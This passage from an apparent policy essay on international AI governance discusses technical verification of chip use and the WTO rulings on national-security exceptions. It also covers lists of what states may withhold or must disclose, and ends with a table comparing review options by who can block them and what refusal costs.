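Separate monitoring devices might avoid that, because both countries could inspect the design and build their own copies. Using them would still require access to the data centres, and a better algorithm might one day let a cheat train a dangerous model on fewer chips than the inspectors track. Technical verification counters secrecy better than any other option, but it does nothing to make a great power accept the devices.

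### Who decides what counts as security

All of these designs have to deal with governments that withhold something by claiming it is a security matter. The best-developed attempt to limit such claims is in trade law. The main agreement on trade in goods lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as a war or another emergency in international relations. For decades, nobody settled whether anyone but the state itself could judge such a claim.

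A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that it could review a state's decision to restrict trade on national security grounds. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its goods from crossing Russian territory to reach Central Asia. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review a security decision, and the United States, which was not a party to the dispute, also argued that such claims were beyond review. The panel held that a state may largely define its own security interests, but that outsiders can check whether an emergency exists. The state must also act in good faith, and its measures must have at least a plausible link to the interest it names. Russia passed this test and won because its relations with Ukraine had been in an obvious state of emergency since 2014.

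In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the tariffs the United States imposed on steel and aluminium in 2018, rejecting its security defence in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. They did not accept that a worldwide glut of metal was an emergency in international relations. Later that month, another panel rejected the security defence of an American rule on labelling goods from Hong Kong.

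The United States replied that it would not remove the tariffs and that the WTO has no authority to second-guess a member's security decisions. In January 2023 it appealed the rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States was blocking new judges. The rulings therefore never took effect.

The dispute is better evidence of how power limits review than of how secrecy does. The tariffs were public, and the panels could judge them without classified files. Weaker states can also file appeals that no judges are there to hear, and some have, but only a state as powerful as the United States could have disabled the court for everyone. Washington would probably respond the same way to a clause that let a panel overrule it on whether a frontier model is a security matter.

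The agreement could instead narrow the disputes in advance by listing what a state may always withhold, such as a model's parameters, training methods and military uses. A second list would cover what the state must always disclose, such as whether a test took place, who carried it out and whether a serious incident followed. SB 53 does something similar for companies. They may redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish, but must generally describe what they removed and why.

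Reviewers could also penalise silence without ruling on whether it was justified, as FATF does when it counts missing evidence against a country. An AI review could let a state withhold whatever it chose, then publish "not shown" beside each unanswered question. The United States could not easily complain that the reviewers had overruled its judgement on security, but it could still disregard the mark, as it has disregarded its low FATF rating on company ownership.

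### The options compared

The last column is a judgement based on what these governments have signed, refused or proposed so far.

| Option | Who can block it | What a state must reveal | What refusal costs | Leading states that might accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | Any state whose consent the founders need; nobody once it is running | Laws, institutions and the tests it has carried out | A published review without its side of the story | Britain, France, Japan and Canada; the United States and China would probably want a veto |
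| Certification with trade penalties | The United States or China, by retaliating or by drawing trading partners away | How its regulator supervises companies | Lost trade, if the club is large enough | EU members, Japan and South Korea; perhaps China in return for chips |
| Confidential review with a public summary | The reviewed state, by limiting access | Sensitive evidence, to a few reviewers | A public note that evidence is missing | Britain and other American allies; the United States perhaps, with a reviewer it trusts |
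| Exchange between the United States and China | Either of them | The same categories of evidence as the other side | The other side's evidence | Both, on narrow subjects and while relations are calm |
| Technical verification | Any state that hosts data centres, and those that make the chips | Where its chips are and what kind of work they do | Suspicion that it is cheating | Possibly both, once the devices exist and neither controls them alone |
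| Laws on companies | The home government, by overriding the law or threatening countries that enforce theirs | Companies' tests and incidents, but little about the state itself | Fines or lost customers for the company | The EU and some American states already have such laws; China supervises its own companies but publishes little |
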